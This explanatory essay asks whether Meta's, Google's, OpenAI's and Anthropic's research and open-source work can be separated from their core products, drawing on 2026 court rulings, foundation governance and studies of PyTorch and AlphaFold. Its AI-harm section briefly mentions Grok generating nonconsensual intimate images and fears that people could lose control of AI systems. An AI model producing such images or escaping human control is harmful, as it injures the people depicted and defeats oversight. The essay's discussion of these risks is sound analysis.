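# Can technology companies' safety and research work be separated from their harmful products?

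## The companies, their products and the question

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also created two of the most widely used pieces of free software. React is a toolkit for building the parts of a website that people see and click, and PyTorch is a toolkit for building and training AI models. Many people who rely on either also think that Instagram harms children, and in 2026 American juries and judges repeatedly ruled against Meta over the harm its products do or over what it told the public about them. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic face a similar tension because they publish research on making AI safe while earning their money by selling AI. The question is whether the good work can be separated from the business that pays for it, and whether it counts in that business's favour.

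### Two kinds of company

A frontier company builds AI systems that are among the most capable in existence, whether or not AI is its main source of income. Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising, which brings in more the longer people look at the screen. OpenAI and Anthropic earn theirs by selling access to their AI models, charging individuals a subscription and businesses for the amount they use.

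A company's core product is what it mainly earns its money from. Meta's is advertising-funded social media, and Anthropic's is access to its models. A company's contributions are the safety research, published science and free software it produces besides what it sells. Some contributions, such as React and PyTorch, are open-source software, which means that anyone may read, use and change the code. Open weights are a looser equivalent for AI models. A model's weights are the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds. Anyone can download and run a model with open weights, such as Meta's Llama models. Open weights give outsiders less than open source does, since a company can publish the weights without sharing its training data and methods.

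Social media companies usually use "safety" to mean protecting users from predators, bullying or compulsive use, while AI labs use it to mean reducing the chance that AI systems cause harm. A large part of safety research at AI labs is alignment, the attempt to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers contrast this with work on capabilities, or what a system can do, though the line between them is often hard to draw in practice.

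An engineer can maintain React, the software library Meta created, without ever thinking about teenagers on Instagram, while a safety researcher at Anthropic studies the same AI models that Anthropic sells. Any argument that treats these two cases alike will probably be wrong about one of them.

### What courts have found about Meta

That a product does harm needs evidence like any other claim, and in Meta's case much of the recent evidence comes from courtrooms.

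In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, who said a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her existing mental health problems. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), her lawyers focused on design features such as endless scrolling and autoplay because the federal law Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The jurors set damages at $6 million, half of it punitive. Good Morning America (2026) put Meta's share at $4.2 million and YouTube's at $1.8 million. The Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* reported that jurors split 10 to 2 on the negligence questions.

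The trial judge refused in June to set the verdict aside. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too. The case matters beyond the sum awarded because it was the first of its kind, and thousands of similar suits were pending. Meta settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles trial during jury selection, as reported in Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Still, Kaley's verdict concerns one person. A "substantial factor" need not be the only cause, and the finding does not establish how many other users suffered as she did.

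A ruling in New Mexico comes closer to that wider question. In the child safety case, one of two the state brought against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law in March 2026 and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. A judge then heard further evidence on whether the platforms were a public nuisance, roughly a harm to the community at large rather than to particular customers. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge concluded that problematic social media use is a cause of the state's youth mental health crisis. The judge also found that Meta built features to maximise the time people spend on its platforms, and that its recommendation systems suggest children's accounts to adult predators when the systems predict that this will lead to engagement. According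 to the New Mexico Department of Justice, Meta must pay a total of $942 million in this case. Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

"A cause" means one cause among several. Both sides in New Mexico submitted evidence that many things shape mental health, including genes, family, friends and neighbourhood, and the judge accepted that children in the state face unusual risks from abuse, violence and poor services. Depression among the young rose fairly steadily from 2009 to 2023, in New Mexico and across the country. Social media spread over the same period, but that does not show how much of the rise it caused. The judge reached a conclusion about causation by weighing expert testimony, two warnings from the US Surgeon General and some of Meta's own internal research on its users. This evidence is serious, but it does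 not measure how much harm Instagram does.

### The settlement and the privacy penalty

Meta reached the largest agreement in August 2026, eight days into a federal trial in California. State attorneys general had alleged that it designed Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use by children and misled the public about the risks. The official count is 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, for up to $17.1 billion (Alaska Department of Law, *Acting Alaska Attorney General Cori Mills Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement*, 2026). Meta (2026) counted 52 attorneys general and about $18 billion because it included Texas. Some coverage gives a figure of 29 states, which is the number that brought children's privacy claims in the trial (The Star, *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement*, 2026).

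That figure is a maximum. The states in the official count will receive at least $12.1 billion, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. Meta will pay most of the difference only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay matching sums.

Meta also agreed to change the product. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. An independent auditor will check compliance. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new independent foundation for research into teenagers' well-being, so some of the company's future support for research will exist because states sued it.

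Meta admitted no liability and denied all wrongdoing, as Scientific American reported. The settlement does not show that the allegations were true, since parties settle when they prefer the terms to continuing the case. It also does not end the litigation, because individuals and school districts keep their own claims, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

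New Mexico's other case was about honesty, not mental health. It grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consulting firm obtained data that a personality quiz had harvested from about 87 million Facebook profiles. In September 2026 jurors found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders about privacy, content moderation and other policies were misleading. The jury counted more than 43 million violations by multiplying the statements by the number of people in the state who might have seen them (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). At $5,000 per violation, state law would have allowed a penalty of more than $219 billion. On October 21 Judge Francis Mathew ordered $25 billion, about $12,000 per New Mexico resident.

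That sum may well be reduced. Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion, and one law professor told Knauth and Novak Jones that the weakest point is that violations were counted without proof that any particular person saw a statement or relied on it. Another thought the same people had been counted many times. A third pointed out that size alone does not make the penalty invalid, because the statute provides for a fine per violation. Meta says it will win on appeal. The jury found that Meta misled the public, which is different from finding that its products made anyone ill.

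### Meta's answer, and what users get

Meta's spokesperson said that mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". On privacy, its lawyers argued that the state never showed that the statements harmed anyone, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Meta also says that teenagers restricted on one app will move to another, so limits on Instagram alone achieve little. This is a claim about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the company, project or person in question. If Meta is right, part of the harm would occur even if Instagram didn't exist. But the same reasoning applies to Meta's good works, including its software, some of whose benefits might also have occurred without the company.

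The products also have benefits. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, told ABC News in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) that the company's platform connects millions of Americans and helps small businesses grow. Its users pay no fee. According to evidence in the child-safety case, Instagram's monthly users in New Mexico in March 2024 included about 1.03 million adults and 195,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17, in a state of some 2.1 million people. Heavy use is weak evidence of benefit when the child-safety suits allege compulsive use, but those suits are about minors, and adults outnumber teenagers on Instagram in New Mexico by about five to one. The August settlement also exempts direct messages from the time limits so that teenagers can keep in touch with friends and family, which suggests that the states thought messaging was worth protecting.

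The core product has benefits of its own, separate from contributions such as React. A fair account has to weigh the harm against those benefits first, then consider what the contributions add.

### Harm done and harm feared from AI

With AI, two sorts of harm need to be kept apart, because the evidence for them is so different.

Some harm has already happened or been credibly alleged, and it resembles the harm that other consumer products do. In 2026 a coalition of attorneys general demanded that xAI, which owns the social network X and the chatbot Grok, stop Grok from generating nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026). In the New Mexico child-safety trial the same year, an expert on online child exploitation described how adults and adolescents can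 misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions. Such complaints can go to a regulator or a jury, much as complaints about Instagram have.

The other sort is a fear that, if AI systems keep becoming more capable, people may use them to do damage on a scale that was previously impossible, or may lose the ability to control them. Some of the labs' own staff have warned of this. No one can sue over such a harm, because it has not yet happened in its full form. The case for taking it seriously rests on arguments, experiments and smaller failures that might be early signs of larger ones.

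A critic who worries only about present harms can judge an AI lab much as they would any maker of a risky product, and may find that its benefits easily outweigh those harms. A critic who fears the loss of human control sees the core product itself, which gets better every year, as the danger. In that critic's view, the lab's safety research addresses a problem the lab is helping to create. It is harder to judge whether that research is still worth having than whether React is.

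### Three questions and a popular argument

The question in the title is really three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The question has three parts. The first is factual, and is whether the contributions depend on the core product or serve it, and if so, how. The second is moral, and is whether the work, if it is good, makes up for the harm. The third is personal, and is what someone who works at such a company, or is thinking of joining one, may conclude about their own job. A programmer might have nothing to do with Instagram and still be wrong to think that free software compensates a child whom Instagram has hurt. A particular job might also be defensible even if the company as a whole is unjustified.

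People who defend these companies, or their own place in them, often run the three together. Set out step by step, the usual argument is this:

1. The company's contributions are valuable.
2. They would not exist without the company.
3. Their value exceeds the harm that the core product does.
4. Therefore the business, or a job in it, is justified.

The argument is worth taking seriously. Its first premise is hard to deny for PyTorch, and the others are at least possible, but each step requires us to accept more than it seems to.

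The claim that the contributions are valuable may be true of a piece of software but false of a research paper that mainly improves the product or the company's reputation. The claim that they would not exist without the company is about a world nobody can observe. Perhaps no one would have built anything like React, or perhaps someone would have built something nearly as good two years later. In the second case, the company deserves much less credit, because it only made the software available sooner and somewhat better.

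Comparing value with harm requires measuring both in a common unit, and the courts have not measured either. The $25 billion penalty is based on a statute and a headcount, the August settlement is a negotiated amount, and Kaley's $6 million covers one person and half of it is punishment. None of these is an estimate of the total harm that Meta's products do. Harm is even harder to measure for the AI labs, because the largest potential harm is a catastrophe, and people disagree enormously about how likely that is.

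Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires the assumption that a benefit to some people can justify a harm to others. For example, the developers who save time with React are mostly not the teenagers who lose sleep over Instagram. The phrase "the business, or a job in it" also combines two conclusions that need separate support, because an employee controls only a small part of what the company does, and someone else might take the job if they left.

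## What would make the work separate from the product

Someone who calls React separate from Instagram might mean that Instagram's managers have no say over React, that nothing in React makes Instagram more compulsive, or only that different people do the work. Any of these could be true without the others, so it is easier to ask about particular ties, which are the ways a company's contributions depend on its core product or serve it.

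### Five ties and a test for each

- Money: does the core product pay for the work? Investors' money counts too if they expect the product to earn it back, which is the usual situation at AI labs.
- Control: can the people who run the product stop the work or redirect it? A manager who has never interfered may still affect what a team dares to propose.
- Purpose: does the company do the work because it helps the product? The help can be indirect, for example by making it easier to hire engineers.
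- Use: do the results flow into the product? This can happen even if nobody planned it.
- Knowledge: does the company decide what outsiders learn from the work? It can do so by choosing which findings to publish, or by keeping the data that anyone would need to check them.

A project can be separate from a company in one way and tied to it in another. Instagram could rely on a library that a volunteer wrote, even if Meta never paid for it or had any say in it. The independent research foundation in Meta's August settlement has a different tie to the company, since it will study data that Meta supplies.

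A popular defense of these companies is that their contributions would not exist without the business. That defense is in tension with the claim that the work is separate from the product. The more React has depended on Instagram's advertising revenue, for example, the harder it is to call the two separate.

Some ties between the work and the product are useful. A study of how Instagram affects teenagers, for example, does them little good unless somebody changes Instagram as a result. But if a product is harmful, work that makes it more effective may add to the harm, so a critic will usually want the company to stop using the work in the product.

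### PyTorch after Meta gave up control

PyTorch provides the best evidence of what happens when a company ends one of its links to a project. Meta released the toolkit in 2017 and ran it until September 2022, when it handed the project to a new PyTorch Foundation. This is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software. Meta now has one seat on the governing board, alongside companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the foundation manages the project's funding, website and code repository, while PyTorch kept its existing arrangements for technical decisions.

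Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, used the handover to study how one company's control of a project affects other companies' willingness to help with it. PyTorch was already open source before 2022, so the handover changed who would decide the project's future without changing who could use the code. Suppose a chip maker spends months getting its processors to run PyTorch well. If Meta alone controls PyTorch, it could later drop support for those processors, and the chip maker's effort would be wasted. Economists call this risk hold-up. A company that only builds applications with PyTorch faces less of it, because the licence lets the company keep using the code and the commands it relies on rarely change. If fear of Meta's control was keeping companies from helping, chip makers should have responded most to the handover.

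Every change to PyTorch is public. Yue and Nagle collected the changes that 4,138 people made between April 2020 and September 2023, and identified their employers from email addresses and online profiles. They then compared how activity changed in different groups using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest to remove the effect of anything that influenced both equally. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because a few companies had heard of the plan privately.

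The percentages below follow from Yue and Nagle's regression estimates. Each is the share of a group's contributors who made at least one change in an average month, counting everyone who contributed at any point in the study.

| Contributors' employer | Before (April 2020 to March 2022) | Transition (April to September 2022) | After (October 2022 to September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12% | 16% | 12% |
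| Chip makers | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Other outside companies | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| No known company | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Chip makers' participation roughly doubled. Yue and Nagle report a 47% rise because they divide by the later level instead of the earlier one. Google counts as a chip maker here because almost all of its changes were meant to make PyTorch run on Google's own processors. Application developers and cloud providers, which mainly use PyTorch, did not increase their participation. Across all outside companies, the rise after the handover was too noisy to be statistically significant.

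Meta's participation climbed during the transition and then fell sharply, ending near its earlier average. Some of its most active contributors made their last changes just before the announcement. The decline relative to unaffiliated contributors is statistically significant when measured from April 2021, but not from April 2020. Yue and Nagle do not claim that the handover caused the decline, since Meta chose the timing and may have given up control because it already planned to invest less. Meta also announced about 11,000 job cuts in November 2022, which could account for part of the decline.

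Overall, the project gained very little, because more work from chip makers roughly made up for less work from Meta. Yue and Nagle warn against promoting shared governance regardless of the consequences, because a company that loses control also loses some of its reason to contribute.

The finding about chip makers holds up fairly well. They showed no similar gain, relative to other companies, on TensorFlow, a rival toolkit that Google still controlled. This suggests that the increase was not just a response to ChatGPT, which appeared two months after the handover. Seats on the new board do not explain the increase either, since it came mainly from chip makers that were not among the first members. Outsiders also tended to do less in the parts of the code where Meta was doing less, so they were not simply filling the gaps Meta left. Nvidia was an exception. It had contributed heavily for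 years but cut back after the handover, perhaps because it already had the influence that other chip makers hoped to gain.

Still, every PyTorch contributor went through the same handover, so there were no unaffected contributors to compare them with. Nagle's research lab also receives money from the Linux Foundation. The paper discloses this and states that the funder had no role in the analysis.

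### Which of PyTorch's ties remain

Meta kept some control over PyTorch after handing it to a foundation. As of July 2024, according to Yue and Nagle, only Meta employees could give final approval to a change in the code. Meta kept this control partly because it runs its own systems on the newest version of PyTorch, so a bad change could break them.

A company's control over an open source project is easy to miss from outside. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) reports interviews with contributors to such projects. One said they would never have guessed that PyTorch came from Facebook, whereas Google's connection to TensorFlow was "kind of obvious". Meta's maintainers were friendly and open to discussion, which is good, but it doesn't mean that they shared control. The paper also describes a company that stopped contributing to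 the projects of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, after Hugging Face changed one project's licence without consulting anyone.

Meta also still pays for much of the work. Its employees made about 71% of all changes to PyTorch from its release until 2024. Yue and Nagle suggest that Meta gains expertise it can use in its products, an advantage in hiring and some influence over where the technology goes, though they call this speculative and note that evidence on hiring is scarce. Meta (2025) describes PyTorch as shortening the path from research to working products. Such motives are common. In *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2025) classifies the commercial incentives behind 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation.

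The knowledge tie was weak from the start. Yue and Nagle, for example, could measure Meta's behaviour from public records. The licence also limits how much any remaining control can matter, because dissatisfied developers may copy the code and continue without Meta. They would have to work without Meta's engineers, though, which would be a serious loss for a project of this size.

### React's newer foundation

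React's move came later and was less complete. Meta announced it in October 2025, and the React Foundation launched on February 24, 2026, again under the Linux Foundation. Carroll (2026), in *The React Foundation*, writes that React no longer belongs to Meta, but The Stack's *React joins the Linux Foundation family* described the foundation as still working to take legal ownership of React. Eight companies sit on the foundation's board, including Amazon, Microsoft, Huawei and Meta.

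The people who write and maintain React, rather than the board, decide what goes into it, so its independence depends partly on who employs them. When Meta announced the move, 14 of the 21 members of the core team worked for Meta, five worked for Vercel, a company that sells web hosting and sponsors a popular framework based on React, and two were independent, according to *Meta will move React to Linux Foundation to address vendor dominance fears* (2025). Meta's head of React also became the foundation's first executive director. At the launch, a provisional council was still working out permanent rules for technical decisions, and the foundation had not yet taken over the code repositories.

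In *Introducing the React Foundation* (2025), Meta promised more than $3 million over five years and a team of engineers working full-time on React. Spread evenly, $3 million is about $600,000 a year, so the engineers' salaries are probably the larger contribution. Meta also said it would keep React as its main tool for building web interfaces. It therefore intends to stay tied to React as both a funder and a user.

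A foundation can reliably prevent only some kinds of control, such as a company changing a project's licence. The owner of a project can normally change the licence for future versions on its own, as the companies behind the databases MongoDB and Redis did. *Why Memory Components Fail* (2026) attributes foundations' protection against this largely to their holding the project's trademark, since a company that changed the licence would have to give up the name. But the paper also describes Buoyant, which employs every core maintainer of a foundation project. Buoyant cannot change the licence, but it can still decide which improvements go into the free version and which go into the one it sells.

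React is not in that position, because Vercel and others also pay for work on it. It is too early to say whether Meta's influence will shrink as the new rules take effect. Either way, the foundation addresses the concern that one company might steer React to suit its own business. That helps developers who worry about Vercel's influence somewhat, but it does much less for a critic of Instagram, since Meta can go on building Instagram with React as before.

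### DeepMind's failed attempt to leave Google

DeepMind's founders tried to make their whole laboratory independent of Google, which bought the London AI company in 2014 and covered its large losses. According to the author Sebastian Mallaby, whose account appears in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), the co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. The founders also suggested giving DeepMind a nonprofit's legal structure, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google refused, and in April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over.

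The $1 billion pledge suggests how hard it is to end a company's control of a lab without also losing its money. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, according to its accounts, and at that rate the pledge would have lasted less than two years. An independent DeepMind would soon have needed another rich backer or a product of its own, and either would have brought new ties.

DeepMind instead had autonomy by custom, which Google could reduce when its business seemed to require it. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to avoid falling behind competitors (Alba and Love, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (2023)). The combined unit builds Gemini, the AI model in many of Google's products, so the use tie became much stronger. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's head. His successor,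 Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis becomes chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and keeps running its drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)).

Several engineers told Fortune that they feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. It is hard for an outsider to tell who is right, because the founders never won a legal guarantee and so there is no agreed standard for judging Google's conduct.

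### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, is a panel of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta funds it through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust is meant to stop Meta from withholding the board's budget in response to an unwelcome ruling. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a particular post unless doing so could break the law. It must respond to the board's broader policy recommendations but may reject them.

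This takes decisions about individual posts out of Meta's control and makes the board less dependent on Meta financially, since Meta has already handed over the money. But that money came from advertising, and a trust that spends its funds eventually needs more. The board also has no power over the design features at issue in the child-safety cases, so it could not have ordered the two-hour daily limit that the states obtained in August.

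The board has sometimes used its independence. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but told the company it could not leave the suspension open-ended, and Facebook set a term of two years. Meta's control over information has been a bigger obstacle. In October 2021 the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts special treatment. Meta can also still change the rules the board applies. In January 2025 the company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised the changes as hasty three months later, after they had taken effect.

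### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

Researchers at a foundation for alignment research would need access to the models that the company sells, a problem that React's foundation does not face. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the research in-house and changed who controls the whole company.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, that nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the directors of the company that sells ChatGPT. A safety committee of the foundation can also halt the release of a model. On paper, this is a much stronger check than anything DeepMind had. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start, and the foundation's wealth was mostly its stake in the company, then about 26%. The foundation is supposed to resist commercial pressure, but its directors may shrink its budget if they delay a profitable model.

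In November 2023, under an earlier version of OpenAI's structure, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. People still disagree about whether those directors acted wisely. They had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not uphold the decision against opposition from the company's employees and its largest investor.

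Anthropic's arrangement relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), which describes the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. Public shareholders get almost no control. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. It lapses only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

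The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule still applies and the founders' share counts towards the supermajority, their 50.1% could block an amendment but not pass one alone.

The arrangement does much to protect Anthropic from outside investors. It does less to separate safety research from the people who run the product, because the founders lead the company and hold most of the votes that don't belong to the trust. The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. A harder test would come if those directors wanted to hold back a model that the founders wanted to sell. The research also depends on the company's income and goes into its models, whoever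 controls the board.

### Four kinds of work compared

Most contributions have no trust or foundation around them. The table applies the five tests to a donated library such as PyTorch and to three kinds of work that usually stay inside a company: a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, an alignment team at an AI lab, and a team at a social media company that studies harm to its users.

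AlphaFold is the furthest from its owner's core product, because knowing a protein's shape doesn't help sell advertising, although Google's parent company also hopes to profit from drug discovery. The alignment team is the closest, because its methods can become part of what the lab sells. For the team studying harm, outsiders should worry most about the ties of control and knowledge, because managers can close the team down and keep unwelcome findings private.

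| Tie | Donated software library | Protein-structure model | Alignment team | Team studying harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Partly: the donor often still pays many of the developers | Yes: advertising pays | Yes: sales of AI, and investors who expect them | Yes: advertising pays |
| Control | Partly: a foundation shares it, but the donor's staff may still approve changes | Yes over future work; little over versions already released openly | Yes, subject to any outside check on the company | Yes |
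| Purpose | Partly: outside help, hiring and influence | Weak for advertising; stronger for drug discovery and reputation | Mixed: safer models are also easier to sell | Mixed: protecting users and protecting the company |
| Use | Yes: the donor builds products with it | Hardly at all in advertising | Yes: methods go into the models | Only if managers act on the findings, which is the point of the work |
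| Knowledge | Weak: the code and its history are public | Weak for what the company publishes; strong for what it holds back | Strong: the company decides what to publish | Strong: the company holds the data and the findings |

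## Open-source software and published science: their value and what would exist without the company

The popular argument starts from two factual premises, that a company's contributions are valuable and that they would not exist without the company. Researchers have tried to quantify the value of these contributions.

### What open-source software is worth

Free software has no price, so in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated what it would cost to replace. They used the size of the most popular open-source programs to estimate how much work went into them, and priced that work at programmers' wages. According to the software company Tidelift, they identified who uses the code partly from data showing which software websites run.

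Rewriting all of the open-source code once would cost an estimated $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a program had to write its own version, it would cost $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much, as heise online's *Harvard study* reported. The larger estimate ranges from $2.6 trillion if the programmers earn Indian wages to $13.2 trillion if they earn American wages.

The two totals differ so much because they are based on different assumptions. The smaller total is based on people cooperating to rewrite the code and share it, and it excludes what everyone would lose while they waited. The larger total is based on thousands of companies each writing the same program from scratch. In practice, someone would write it once and sell copies, and some users would do without. The true loss is therefore probably well above $4.15 billion and well below $8.8 trillion.

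Neither total can be credited to Meta, Google or any small group of companies, because both cover widely used open-source code in general, including work by volunteers, universities and many smaller firms. About 3,000 developers account for roughly 95% of the value, but that figure doesn't show how concentrated the work is among their employers.

Even if we knew one company's share, the result would depend on which total we used. A tenth of the smaller total is $415 million, and a tenth of the larger is $880 billion. With a range that wide, comparing the value with the harm could support almost any conclusion.

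### AlphaFold's value to science

AlphaFold 2 is a better documented case. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Google DeepMind's system predicts a protein's shape from the order of the molecules in its chain. The company released the code in 2021 and, with a publicly funded European laboratory, put more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, and many graduate students in biology now learn to use AlphaFold as a standard tool, according to Fortune (2025).

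Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, linked AlphaFold 2 to about 550,000 publications by almost 2 million researchers. That count includes papers that never mention AlphaFold but cite other papers that do. About 218,000 articles used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Researchers who built on AlphaFold published only 2.5% more papers than they otherwise would have, about the same gain as from other recent advances in the field, but they submitted 45% to 49% more experimentally determined protein structures. Google DeepMind supported the study. The Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and says it kept full control of the methods.

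*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) comes closer to isolating AlphaFold's causal effect on research. Scientists already knew the structures of some proteins before 2021, so AlphaFold added little information about those, while for other proteins it supplied the first structure. The paper compares research on the two groups before and after the release, using a curated database of about 570,000 proteins, of which only 8% had an experimental structure. Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to the others. The paper found no similar rise in early drug research over the first three years, although those results are noisy and drug development is slow.

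Hill and Stein also found that the total number of structures solved by experiment barely changed, which seems to conflict with the 45% to 49% increase. Both results could be right, because Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with those who did not, and other work that Hill and Stein cite suggests that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for this by matching researchers with similar records, but matching can miss differences such as ambition or a new grant. The evidence that AlphaFold changed which proteins scientists study is stronger than the evidence that it made them more productive.

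AlphaFold clearly satisfies the first premise, but the second is less certain. In July 2021, on the day DeepMind published its method, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, a free system that was nearly as accurate. Baker's team had designed it after hearing DeepMind describe AlphaFold 2 at a conference, so it doesn't prove that academics would have succeeded alone, but it suggests they could succeed once they knew roughly what worked. Both systems also learned from structures that scientists had spent decades determining and depositing in a public archive. Hill and Stein put the number of unique structures at roughly 130,000. At $100,000 each, they would cost $13 billion to produce, and DeepMind did not pay for them.

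### How to count what would have existed anyway

A company's contribution is the value of its work minus the value of what would have existed without it. Suppose a company releases a software library that saves users $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in all. Without the company, someone else would have released a slightly worse library two years later, saving users $80 million a year, or $640 million over the remaining eight years. The company's contribution is therefore $360 million.

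Of that sum, $200 million comes from the company's library being worth $20 million a year more than the rival for ten years. The other $160 million comes from sparing users a two-year wait for the rival. The company would therefore deserve more credit if the rival took longer to arrive, and less if the rival were better.

| What would have happened without the company | Value to users over ten years | The company's contribution |
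|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds a substitute | $0 | $1 billion |
| A rival worth $80 million a year appears two years later | $640 million | $360 million |
| An equally good rival appears at once | $1 billion | $0 |
| A better rival, worth $110 million a year, appears at once | $1.1 billion | −$100 million |

When people say that a contribution "would not exist without the company", they often mean only that this particular library would not exist. That is usually true, but the company deserves credit for the full $1 billion only if nobody would have built a substitute. As in the last row, a company can do harm by giving something away if its free product drives out a better one. A full account would also subtract the value of what the library's engineers would otherwise have done with their time.

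### PyTorch and its rivals

PyTorch is hard to assign to a row of the table. When Meta released it in early 2017, researchers already had several free toolkits, including Google's TensorFlow and the University of Montreal's Theano. At the time, TensorFlow users had to lay out a whole calculation before running any of it, which made mistakes hard to trace. PyTorch runs each step as the program reaches it, and many researchers found this much easier.

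Chainer, a toolkit that the Japanese start-up Preferred Networks released in 2015, used that approach before PyTorch did, and PyTorch's developers drew on it. They also built on Torch, a toolkit that researchers in Switzerland had started in 2002. On this view, the main ideas were already public, and Meta mostly added skilled engineers and years of steady funding.

But Meta's funding may have been decisive. Preferred Networks was tiny next to Meta and might not have been able to maintain a toolkit for the whole field. Google introduced a step-by-step mode for TensorFlow later in 2017 and made it the default in 2019, perhaps because it was losing users to PyTorch. Without that competition, researchers might have spent more years using a clumsier toolkit that Google controlled. If so, Meta deserves credit for prompting improvements to TensorFlow as well as for building PyTorch.

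Competition from large companies also had a drawback. Montreal announced the end of Theano's development in 2017, and Preferred Networks stopped developing Chainer in 2019 and moved its own researchers to PyTorch. Perhaps Chainer would have become an equally good toolkit if Meta had supported it instead of PyTorch, or perhaps TensorFlow would have displaced it anyway. The second row of the table seems the most likely description, since a substitute would probably have come later and been somewhat worse. Most of the answer depends on how much later and how much worse, which nobody knows.

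### When Bell had to share its patents

A 1956 court settlement helps answer the related question of whether research funded by a dominant business needs that dominance to be useful to the public. The Bell System ran most of America's telephone network and funded Bell Labs, where scientists invented the transistor. The US government had accused Bell of shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market. Under the settlement, Bell remained a telecommunications monopoly but had to license all its existing patents free of charge.

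Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared how much later invention built on Bell's patents and on closely matched patents owned by other companies. Free licensing led to a lasting increase in inventions based on Bell's work. In a 2017 version, Watzinger and colleagues put the increase at 17% and attributed it mainly to young and small companies. The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Within the industry, free patents may have been of little use because Bell bought most of its equipment from its own manufacturing arm, which left newcomers few possible customers.

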